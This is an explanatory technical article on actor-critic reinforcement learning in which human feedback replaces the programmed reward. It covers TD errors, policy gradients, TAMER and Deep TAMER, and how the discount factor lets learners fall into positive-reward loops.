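# Actor-critic learning with a critic trained on human feedback

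## Policies, values and the temporal-difference error

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number that grades how well it is doing. Actor-critic methods have two learned components. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how well things will go from then on. The gap between that prediction and what actually happens determines which choices the actor makes more often. Usually an engineer writes the grading rule in advance, such as a point for each object picked up and a penalty for each fall. When the critic learns from human feedback, a person supplies the grades instead, by pressing a key, taking over the controls or picking the better of two results.

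The standard early example of the design is the system that Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Its two simple adaptive elements learned to balance a hinged pole by pushing the cart beneath it. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track, and this signal might come long after the push that caused the failure. One element adjusted the control rule, and the other, the "adaptive critic element", learned to convert the rare failure signal into an evaluation of each moment.

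### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, which is a single number, and arrives in a new state s′. For a robot arm, the state might be a list of joint angles and the action a small rotation of the elbow. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The next state and reward depend on the current state and action through fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

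The actor is the policy, π(a|s), a function with adjustable parameters θ that gives the probability of each action in each state. Using probabilities keeps the learner trying alternatives and means that a small change in θ produces a small change in behaviour.

What the learner should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

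The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value, and at γ = 0.99 for about 90 percent. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away add little to the sum. Some researchers take γ to express a real preference for sooner rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to run and to stand up in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They use γ only to reduce noise in their estimates, and accept that ignoring late rewards distorts the goal somewhat.

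### Value, action value and advantage

Three quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. Each one depends on the policy the learner is following at the time.

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

This is the value of a state: the return to expect from s if the learner carries on behaving as it does now. (E stands for the average over everything that chance might do.)

Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

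This is the action value: the return to expect if the learner takes action a once and then goes back to its usual behaviour.

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

This is the advantage: how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classes V and Q under prediction, meaning that they describe how much reward a fixed policy will collect. Finding a better policy is a separate task, which Rawat calls control. The critic predicts, and the actor is the policy being improved.

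Suppose a robot faces two buttons. The left one leads to a return of 10 and the right one to a return of 4. If the robot picks at random, V = 7, the left button has an advantage of +3 and the right one an advantage of −3. If the robot has learned to press left nine times in ten, V rises to 9.4 and the left button's advantage shrinks to +0.6, though its return is still 10. V is the average of the Q values weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy.

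### The policy gradient

The actor improves by gradient ascent. The algorithm estimates which small change to θ would raise the expected return fastest, takes a short step that way and repeats. The direction looks hard to compute, because changing θ alters the actions and also the states that the learner then reaches, and the second effect depends on an environment whose workings are unknown. The policy gradient theorem removes the difficulty: the answer contains no term for how the distribution of states shifts. In the form that Schulman and colleagues use, with J for the expected return, the gradient is

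∇J(θ) = E[ Σ Ψ ∇log π(a|s) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and Ψ is some measure of how good the action at that step was. In practice the learner acts, measures Ψ and applies

θ ← θ + α Ψ ∇log π(a|s)

with a small step size α. The vector ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. A positive Ψ moves θ along it and a negative Ψ moves θ the other way, in proportion to the size of Ψ. The logarithm is there for a reason. Its gradient equals ∇π divided by π, and dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that common actions get more updates than rare ones simply because they come up more.

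Ψ can be the total reward of the episode, the reward that follows the action, Q, or the advantage. All four give the same gradient on average, but they differ greatly in noise. The total reward mixes the effect of one action with the effects of every action before and after it, so a good action in a bad episode gets a low score, and this error averages out only over many episodes.

Much of this noise goes away if the learner subtracts a baseline, a quantity b(s) that depends on the state and not on the action. The average update stays where it was, because

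Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so if every action gets the same bonus, the bonuses' effects on the policy cancel out.

The two-button example shows how subtracting V makes the updates vary less. Let a single parameter θ control the choice, with left having probability 1/(1+e^−θ), and start at θ = 0, where both buttons are equally likely. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. With the raw return as Ψ, pressing left yields an update of 10 × 0.5 = 5 and pressing right yields 4 × (−0.5) = −2, for an average of 1.5. Adding 100 to both returns doesn't change which button is better, but the two updates become 55 and −52. The average is still 1.5, but the update from any single press is now a very poor estimate of that average. With V subtracted from the return, the update is exactly 1.5 whichever button the robot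 presses.

Using V as the baseline turns Ψ into the advantage. According to *Subjective functions* (2025), this gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. Schulman and colleagues claim only "almost the lowest possible variance", and this weaker claim is correct. In the original example, when the robot already presses left nine times in ten, the baseline that removes all variance is 4.6, while V is 9.4. V is still the natural choice because subtracting it removes whatever all the actions in a state have in common, and a learner can estimate it.

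### One actor-critic step

In practice, neither V nor the advantage is known, so an actor-critic method learns an approximate V, with its own parameters w, at the same time as the policy. From here on, V(s) also stands for the critic's current estimate. One step of the simplest version runs as follows.

1. The actor draws an action a from π(a|s) and carries it out.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
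3. The learner computes the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the episode has just ended, V(s′) counts as zero.
4. The critic updates: w ← w + α_w δ ∇V(s).
5. The actor updates: θ ← θ + α_θ δ ∇log π(a|s).

The new state then becomes the current one and the loop starts again.

V(s) is the critic's prediction of the return before the action. The sum r + γV(s′) is a prediction of the same return one step later, when one reward is known. Suppose the critic predicted 5, the reward was 1, the next state has a predicted value of 6 and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the outcome was better than predicted, and the actor makes the action more probable. If the critic is a table with one entry per state and a step size of 0.1, its entry for s rises from 5 to 5.14. If the same transition happens again and the other entries haven't changed, δ will be 1.26, so the actor's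 update shrinks as the critic's prediction improves.

Step 4 trains the critic partly on its own later prediction, V(s′), which is called bootstrapping. This lets the actor and the critic learn at every step without waiting for the episode to finish. In strict usage, a value function is a "critic" only if it bootstraps, and one that is only subtracted from observed returns is a "baseline". In looser usage, both are called critics.

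Step 5 puts δ where the policy gradient had Ψ, and the substitution needs some justification. Fix a state and an action, and average δ over all the rewards and next states that could follow. If V is exact for the current policy,

E[δ | s, a] = E[r + γV(s′) | s, a] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The middle step holds because Q(s,a) is, by definition, the expected reward for the action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. So δ is a noisy estimate of the advantage. Its noise comes from a single step, whereas the noise in a full return comes from every step until the end of the episode. This argument requires V to be exact. If the critic is inaccurate, δ is generally biased, and averaging over more data doesn't remove the bias.

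### Eligibility traces

One-step updates pass information back slowly. When a reward arrives, step 4 corrects the value of the state just before it, and earlier states learn of it only on later visits. An eligibility trace speeds this up. It is a running record e of recent gradients, which fades at each step:

e ← γλe + ∇V(s)

w ← w + α_w δ e

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. At λ = 0 only the current state changes, as in the basic loop. If γλ = 0.9, a state from five steps ago still receives about 59 percent of the correction, and one from twenty steps ago about 12 percent. The actor can keep its own trace, built from ∇log π(a|s), so that a late reward also strengthens the earlier actions that may have led to it. Working out which actions did is the credit assignment problem. A trace does not solve this problem, because it credits every recent action, whether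 or not the action contributed to the reward.

Schulman and colleagues reach much the same place by looking forward. Their generalized advantage estimate for the action at time t is a fading sum of the TD errors that come after it:

Â = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the TD error, which has low variance but inherits any error in the critic. With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out of the sum, leaving the observed return minus V(s). This introduces no bias however wrong V is, but it is as noisy as the returns. Values in between trade bias against variance. "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that the best λ in its experiments was much lower than the best γ. It suggests this is because discounting biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only to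 the extent that the critic is inaccurate.

### A person in place of the reward function

The loop does not depend on where r comes from. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, ran an actor-critic algorithm with traces on the elbow joint of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with electrical signals from a person's forearm muscles as part of the state. In one condition, a formula computed the reward from the joint's distance to its target angle. In another, a person pressed one key for +1 or a different key for −0.5, and that number replaced the formula's output in the equation for δ. The symbol h denotes such a number, the human signal.

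The temporal-difference error can be calculated the same way when human feedback replaces the reward function, but the assumptions behind it may not hold. A reward function gives a reward immediately at every step, and always gives the same reward for the same event. People react late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the delay at roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The wheeled robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a key press arrived some 6 to 24 decisions after the action it referred to.

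People are also silent much of the time, and several studies have found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. If the software records silence as a reward of zero, silence can act as a punishment. For example, if a critic has learned to predict praise and assigns a value of 5 to both the current state and the next, then with γ = 0.9 and no key press, δ = 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. The actor becomes slightly less likely to repeat what it just did, even though the trainer may have been content with it. Inconsistent feedback adds to the problem, since the same trainer may praise a movement on one occasion and ignore or punish it on another.

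A trainer usually presses keys to steer the learner toward a target behaviour, without working out what total reward those presses add up to. An algorithm that maximises this total can collect reward in ways the trainer never intended. MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier work in which learners fell into "positive reward cycles", loops of behaviour that kept earning praise without completing the task. They conclude that a key press is better read as a comment on what the learner just did than as an amount to accumulate, which leaves open what a critic trained on such comments should predict.

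## What the critic learns from a trainer's signal

Suppose a trainer watches a robot step toward a door and presses the key for +1. A critic can learn to predict the feedback the trainer tends to give for that action in that state, or to predict the discounted sum of that feedback and all later feedback. The choice changes how the robot behaves, even if the trainer presses the same keys.

In the first case the critic is a function Ĥ(s,a), and its loss on one piece of feedback is

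L = (h − Ĥ(s,a))²

Minimising this is supervised regression, the same procedure that fits a house-price model to past sales. In the second case the critic is a value function, and its loss includes its own next prediction:

L = (h + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))²

Here a′ is the action the learner takes in s′, and training treats γQ(s′,a′) as a constant. The expression inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error for action values, with h in place of r.

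When γ = 0, the middle term disappears and the two losses are identical. A critic that predicts only the immediate signal is therefore a value function for a myopic learner, one that gives the future no weight.

The two critics can assign very different values to the same behaviour. Suppose a path to a goal takes ten steps, the episode ends at the goal, and the trainer gives +1 for every correct step. The first critic learns that a correct step is worth 1 anywhere on the path. The second, at γ = 0.9, learns values that fall from about 6.5 for the first step to 1 for the last, because fewer key presses remain as the learner approaches the goal.

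### TAMER

The best-known critic of the first kind is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) based it on the observation that a person who understands the task can judge an action within a second or so, with its later consequences already in mind. An ordinary reward, by contrast, may arrive long after the action that earned it. If the trainer's key presses reflect that judgement, they already define a policy, and the critic does not need to add up future signals.

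At every time step, a TAMER program does the following.

1. It reads h, the feedback that has arrived since the previous step. If h is zero, it goes straight to step 4.
2. It divides the credit for h among the learner's recent actions.
3. It adjusts Ĥ to predict h better.
4. It observes the current state, computes Ĥ for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone treat a signal of zero as silence and skip the update, so silence can't act as a punishment. A silent trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped giving feedback because the learner is already good enough.

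Step 2 deals with reaction time. Knox and Stone assume that each key press refers to one earlier action, and they choose a probability distribution f for the delay between the action and the key press. The credit for an action is the probability that it was the target. If the action began t₂ seconds before the key press and ended t₁ seconds before it, its credit is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

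For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone modeled the trainer's reaction delay as a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, because the distribution assumes nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The step before it overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds and gets 0.25. The two before that get 0.375 each, which brings the total credit to 1.

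Knox and Stone's Ĥ is linear: it multiplies a list of features φ(s,a) by a list of weights w. The program predicts h from the credited actions together and corrects the weights by the error:

error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

w ← w + α × error × Σ cᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

If the three credited actions above had predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the combined prediction would be 0.35. A key press of +1 would then give an error of 0.65, and all three actions would share in the correction, including some that the trainer didn't mean to reward. Over many key presses, though, the actions that the trainer means to judge receive credit more consistently than the actions around them.

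TAMER has no separate actor, since step 4 takes the policy directly from the critic. Ĥ only has to rank the actions in each state correctly, even if its predictions don't match the size of the trainer's signals. The program never tries actions at random. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer can punish that action until Ĥ's prediction for it drops below the prediction for another action, and the program then switches. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good, but TAMER may never try a better action that the trainer hasn't thought of.

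### Tetris, Mountain Car and a robot

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In Tetris, an action was the final placement of a falling piece, and pieces came slowly enough for trainers to judge each placement separately. Nine people each trained a program after two practice runs. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further.

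TAMER's strength here is that it learns quickly. In Knox and Stone's experiments, Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns action values from temporal-difference errors and eligibility traces, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best methods in the literature eventually far outperformed TAMER. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500.

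The second task was Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 episodes, the first as practice. On average, the TAMER cars beat a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned to learn quickly. For the first five episodes they also beat a version tuned for performance over all 20, and after that the two were about level. Cars with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa versions, while cars with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for all 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

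In both tasks, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest score, but the programs never received the score. So the results show that key presses alone can give a program enough information to learn a task quickly. They are weaker evidence of how well people could teach a behaviour that has no score.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Knox taught a wheeled robot called Nexi five ways of moving in relation to an object he could carry, such as approaching it, turning away from it or keeping a conversational distance. The algorithm stayed the same throughout, and only the feedback and the way he moved the object changed. Teaching the robot to approach took 27.3 minutes of active training.

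Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because the robot recorded a different state or action from the one Knox thought he was judging. The robot took a moment to start moving after each command, so a key press could be credited to the wrong action. Sometimes the cameras lost sight of the object, and the robot kept using its last known position. The team lengthened the actions and added an alarm for lost tracking. A delay distribution corrects for a trainer's slow reactions, but not for a mismatch between the situation the trainer is judging and the one in the data. The study shows that such teaching is possible, but it doesn't establish that it is easy, since the only trainer was also an author.

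### Deep TAMER

A linear Ĥ needs someone to choose good features, which is hard when the state is an image. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The state was the game's two most recent frames, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total.

A network of that size would normally need far more feedback than a person can give in one sitting. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing half in advance, without feedback, as part of an autoencoder, which pairs a network that compresses an image with another that reconstructs it. The first network learned to reduce the two frames to 100 numbers, using frames from a simulated player that moved at random. During the session with the trainer, this half stayed fixed, and only the layers that predicted h from those numbers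 kept learning.

The loss also handles delay a little differently:

L = c × (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

As before, c is the probability that the feedback refers to this action, now computed with a delay distributed uniformly between 0.2 and 4 seconds. TAMER fits a weighted sum of its predictions to h. Deep TAMER fits each prediction to h separately and gives more weight to the actions that the feedback is more likely to refer to. It also stores every pair of action and feedback in a replay buffer. The program updates once when new feedback arrives and at regular intervals on samples from the buffer, so it keeps learning while the trainer is silent.

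According to Warnell and colleagues, 15 minutes of feedback produced a player that outscored humans at Bowling, often including its own trainer. Several earlier deep reinforcement learning systems had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training. The 15 minutes covers only the human's time, since the autoencoder had already been trained on simulated frames. Although Bowling is only one game, the result shows that a critic can learn from a short session even when its input is raw images, provided that most of the network needs no human labels.

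### Why long horizons can fail

A myopic critic needs the trainer to comment on behaviour in every kind of situation that matters, because Ĥ records which action the trainer likes in each situation. A critic that looks ahead could in principle need much less feedback. A signal of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else could be enough for it to learn a route, and to find another if the first were blocked.

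Human signals rarely look like that. Take a learner four steps from a goal that ends the episode, and a trainer who gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step back. (These are the key values that Mathewson and Pilarski used for their robot arm.) If the learner walks straight to the goal, it collects

1 + γ + γ² + γ³

If it steps forward and back forever, it collects

1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

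Looping is worth more than finishing at γ = 0.99 (about 25.4 versus 3.9) but less at γ = 0.7 (about 1.3 versus 2.5). Looping can be worth more even when the trainer's feedback is ordinary, because each round trip earns a net +0.5 and reaching the goal ends further reward.

Under the best policy at γ = 0.99, the learner walks to the square next to the goal and paces back and forth there, earning a total of about 26.9. On that square, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and continuing to pace earns (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). Pacing earns more whenever γ is above about 0.82. If the trainer punished a step back as heavily as they praised a step forward, the loop from the start would be worth only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, and the problem would go away.

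Trainers tend not to be that strict. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to a general preference for praise. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) collected evidence of that preference. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the learner generally performed worst. Of 46 trainers in two TAMER studies, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had trained Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

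Researchers seem to have adapted to this without noticing. Reinforcement learning with a programmed reward rarely uses a discount factor γ below 0.9, yet Knox and Stone found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in most earlier work with human signals. The one apparent exception, a prosthetic-arm study, used γ = 0.99, but discounting applies at every time step and its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 percent of its full value.

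### Testing the discount factor

Knox and Stone tested the explanation in two ways. First, they froze the models of human feedback from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each one as the reward function for a new learner, with a range of discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the limit of 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. As the learners got worse at the task, the total human reward predicted by the models went up.

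One weakness of this experiment, which Knox and Stone point out, is that the trainers had originally taught a myopic learner and might have behaved differently with one that looked ahead. So the second experiment had people train learners that already used the discount factor under test. The task was a 30-square maze in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Trainers recruited online pressed keys for +1 and −1, and training ended after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

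The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, kept TAMER's method of modelling feedback but used the model as a reward function. It knew the layout of the maze, and about 40 times per move it went through every square and recalculated its value:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′) ]

The learner used value iteration, which computes values by planning and doesn't have to wait for experience. It could therefore respond almost at once to each change in the reward model Ĥ, with behaviour close to the best possible for that model. If it still failed the task, the problem was the reward it was maximising.

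Success fell steadily as γ rose. Learners with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Of the 42 trainers whose data Knox and Stone kept, 35 produced a reward model with at least one loop of net positive reward. A learner that maximised the undiscounted total would have circled such a loop forever.

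Some trainers did adapt. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. Punishment makes ending the episode attractive because ending it is the only way to stop losing points. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment had still created a positive loop somewhere in the maze. Each discount factor had only seven to ten trainers, but the result agrees with the Mountain Car analysis and with the arithmetic.

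### Tasks that do not end

Part of the trouble is that reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off further praise. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) removed that penalty by making the task continuing. When the learner reached the goal, it went back to the start, and later rewards still counted toward the value of earlier actions.

In the four-step example, the learner can now walk the route repeatedly and receive +1 at every step. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 100, compared with 25.4 for the loop, and finishing beats looping at every γ below 1. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of all policies equally, so a uniformly generous trainer does no harm. In an episodic task, it favours whichever policy keeps the episode going longest.

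The maze results changed accordingly. With 20 to 23 trainers for each discount factor, success was about equally common at every γ below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone also tested what the successful learners had picked up beyond the route itself by starting them on ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 learners found the goal from all ten. Knox and Stone then blocked the path just before the goal, so that the learner needed a different route. Nine of the 19 learners with γ = 0.99 reached the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at the lower values. A longer horizon is expected to give this advantage, but learners with different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze during training.

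Value iteration over every square is practical only in a tiny world. In a further experiment, the learner used a planner that concentrated its updates on squares near its current position. At γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the median learner took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again responsible. All values started at zero, so mostly positive feedback made familiar squares look better than unfamiliar ones, and the learner stayed on them. The trainer therefore could not give feedback on the squares near the goal.

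Knox and Stone didn't test an actor-critic method here, but the one-step critic described earlier also updates only the states it visits, or those in its recent trace. VI-TAMER's success in a continuing maze is therefore not evidence that an ordinary temporal-difference critic would succeed with the same feedback. Their continuing version of Mountain Car, which used a form of Sarsa(λ), is a closer test. It did better than the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upward, but still performed poorly above 0.9. It did best at γ = 0.7, though the small lead over γ = 0 was not statistically significant.

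Making every signal negative, so that the learner hurries to end the episode, avoids the problem only if every ending is a good one. Knox and Stone tested a task with a bad ending by adding a pit closer to the start than the goal was, so that constant punishment would teach the learner to jump into the pit. With γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER again did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version, a learner with a weaker, local planner beat VI-TAMER. Being worse at maximising an objective can help when the objective is wrong, and Knox and Stone's explanation is that this learner was less able to find the positive loops.

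One recommendation is to use a low discount factor for present-day applications and to treat tasks as continuing in research on longer horizons. For a temporal-difference critic, the evidence supports using a low discount factor more firmly than it supports treating tasks as continuing.

### Combining human feedback with an environment reward

Sometimes the task also has a programmed reward, and the human signal is added to speed up learning. The programmed reward usually needs a long horizon. In Mountain Car, for example, it is −1 per step, so the learner can't tell a good action from a bad one until it adds up the steps to the goal. The human signal has so far worked best with a short horizon.

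*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares eight ways of using human feedback and programmed reward in sequence. A person first trains the model Ĥ, and then Sarsa(λ) learns from the programmed reward with the help of the finished model. With low initial values, four of the eight beat Sarsa(λ) alone in both total reward and final performance.

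Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, adapted two of these methods so that the person could train while Sarsa(λ) was learning. In "reward shaping", the learner adds a weighted Ĥ to the programmed reward:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)

In "action biasing", the value function learns from the programmed reward alone, and Ĥ only affects which action the learner takes:

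a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a) ]

The formulas for reward shaping and action biasing look similar, but they differ in how far ahead they count the human signal. Under reward shaping, Q sums future values of Ĥ with the same discount factor as the programmed reward, which was 1 here. Action biasing uses only the immediate Ĥ, so the discount factor is 0 for the human signal, while the programmed reward keeps its own.

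Two of the paper's authors acted as trainers and gave feedback for ten episodes, starting at the beginning or after 20 or 60 episodes. Learning continued to episode 500. Action biasing beat Sarsa(λ) at all three starting points, averaging roughly 98 to 104 steps per episode. Reward shaping averaged 131 to 162. It helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainers stopped and took about 100 more episodes to recover.

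The feedback model was useful while the trainer was there. The collapse came later, as the critic bootstrapped on the model's output and spread predicted praise from state to state. Knox and colleagues conclude that human and programmed rewards should not have the same discount factor. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two methods also used different scaling constants for the weight, but the timing of the collapse supports their conclusion.

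The same study shows that setting γ = 0 does not always prevent loops. When a program always chose the action with the highest Ĥ, some of the trained models sent the car in circles from certain starting positions. A myopic learner has no incentive to stay in a loop, but a few wrongly ranked actions can still lead it back to where it began. Combining these flawed models with a programmed reward through action biasing fixed the problem, and the learners that used them did about as well as the others.

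### Adding an actor for continuous actions

All these programs choose an action by comparing the predictions for every available one. This is easy with three actions but impossible when the action can take any value within a range, such as a force. The program must then either search for the best value at each step or use a separate policy that proposes one.

Vien and Ertel took the second route in 2012, when they extended TAMER with an actor-critic algorithm. *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien, Ertel and Chung, 2013) presents the resulting framework, ACTAMER. It can model the trainer's signal with any general type of function approximator, such as a linear model or a neural network. Vien and colleagues report that people successfully trained it on versions of Mountain Car and Cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, with continuous states and actions. They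 also combined it with an environment reward, both in sequence and simultaneously. Both tasks are small standard benchmarks, so the results are better evidence that the approach can work than of how far it extends. A later continuous version of Deep TAMER addressed the same problem with deep networks.

The policy gradient shows in general how an actor can learn from a critic that predicts only the immediate signal. At γ = 0, the action value is simply Ĥ(s,a), so the actor's update becomes

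θ ← θ + α [ Ĥ(s,a) − b(s) ] ∇log π(a|s)

where b(s) is the average of Ĥ over the actions that the policy might take. Suppose the policy draws a force from a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and θ is the mean. For this curve, ∇log π(a|s) is simply the drawn force minus the mean. If the policy draws 3 and the critic's prediction for 3 is 0.4 above average, the mean rises by 0.4α. If it draws 1 and the prediction is 0.4 below average, the mean also rises by 0.4α, because both factors are negative. The policy moves toward forces that the trainer is likely to praise without ever having to compare all of them.

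## How the temporal-difference error changes the policy

The policy in the last example sampled its force from a bell curve of fixed width, and its critic predicted only the immediate signal. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) also used a bell curve, but their policy learned its width, and their critic predicted later signals as well. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that turns electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into motor commands. Adjusting one usually takes an expert. Pilarski and colleagues wanted wearers to teach the limb new movements themselves, by approving or disapproving of what it did.

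### The algorithm line by line

The program uses tile coding to describe each state as a long list of zeros and ones, x(s). Tile coding lays many overlapping grids over the possible states and marks the cell of each grid that contains the current state. Neighbouring states share many cells, so learning in one state carries over to those around it. The critic is linear, so V(s) = w·x(s) is the sum of the weights w of the marked cells.

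At every time step, the program does the following.

1. It computes the mean and spread of the policy in the current state: μ = θ_μ·x(s) and σ = σ₀ exp(θ_σ·x(s)), where σ₀ is the starting spread. The exponential keeps σ positive.
2. It draws an action a from the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and carries it out.
3. It reads the human signal h and the new state s′.
4. It computes the TD error: δ = h + γ w·x(s′) − w·x(s).
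5. It updates the critic: e_w ← λe_w + x(s), then w ← w + α_w δ e_w.
6. It updates the mean: e_μ ← λe_μ + (a − μ) x(s), then θ_μ ← θ_μ + α_θ δ e_μ.
7. It updates the spread: e_σ ← λe_σ + [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1] x(s), then θ_σ ← θ_σ + α_θ δ e_σ.

The temporal-difference error, δ, drives all three updates, each of which has its own eligibility trace. The critic does not evaluate the action itself, so the actor can learn only from whether the action it sampled turned out better or worse than predicted. Some later methods instead learn Q(s,a) and use its gradient to adjust the actor toward actions with higher estimated value.

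The factors in steps 6 and 7 come from the policy gradient. For a normal distribution, log π(a|s) equals −log σ − (a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Its derivatives are

∂ log π / ∂μ = (a − μ)/σ²

∂ log π / ∂ log σ = (a − μ)²/σ² − 1

A positive δ moves the mean toward the action taken. It also widens the spread if that action was more than one standard deviation from the mean and narrows it if the action was closer. Each change makes the same action more likely next time. A negative δ reverses both changes.

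Step 6 leaves out the division by σ² because it would make the updates to the mean larger as σ shrinks. Degris, Pilarski and Sutton (2012) report in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action in Practice* that this caused instability, and they cancelled the division by multiplying the step size by σ². In their tests with programmed rewards, the change raised the best average reward on a pendulum task from 0.53 to 0.79, out of a possible 1, but lowered the best average return on Mountain Car from −189 to −308.

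The same tests show how much the critic contributes. Without one, the best average return on Mountain Car was −3,297.

### One step in numbers

Take h = +0.5, γ = 0.9, V(s) = 0.40 and V(s′) = 0.60. Then

δ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.64

Suppose the action is a motor speed, the policy has μ = 50 and σ = 200, and the program drew a = 150. Pilarski and colleagues used step sizes of 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor, each divided by the number of marked cells, so that the changes to those cells add up to one step of that size. If the traces hold nothing from earlier steps, the updates are as follows.

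- V(s) rises by 0.1 × 0.64, from 0.40 to 0.464.
- μ rises by 0.01 × 0.64 × 100, from 50 to 50.64.
- The action was half a standard deviation from the mean, so the factor for the spread is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Log σ falls by 0.0048, and σ goes from 200 to about 199.

If the program had drawn −50 and the trainer had praised that, μ would have fallen to 49.36 instead. One key press barely changes the policy, so the program has to collect many.

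If the trainer keeps praising the learner in this state and V(s′) stays at 0.60, δ shrinks by a tenth on each visit: 0.64, then 0.576, then 0.518. V(s) approaches 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04. Once it is there, the same praise gives

δ = 0.5 + 0.54 − 1.04 = 0

and none of the weights change. Praise that the critic already predicts teaches the learner nothing. If the trainer now stays silent, the result is

δ = 0 + 0.54 − 1.04 = −0.50

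A key press of −0.5 would cause the same error in a state where V(s) = 0.54, the value at which the critic predicts silence. As in the earlier example, silence acts as a punishment, and μ moves away from the action the learner just took. Each silent visit also lowers V(s), until it returns to 0.54 and the effect disappears. Trainers who give less praise as the learner improves can therefore punish it for good actions.

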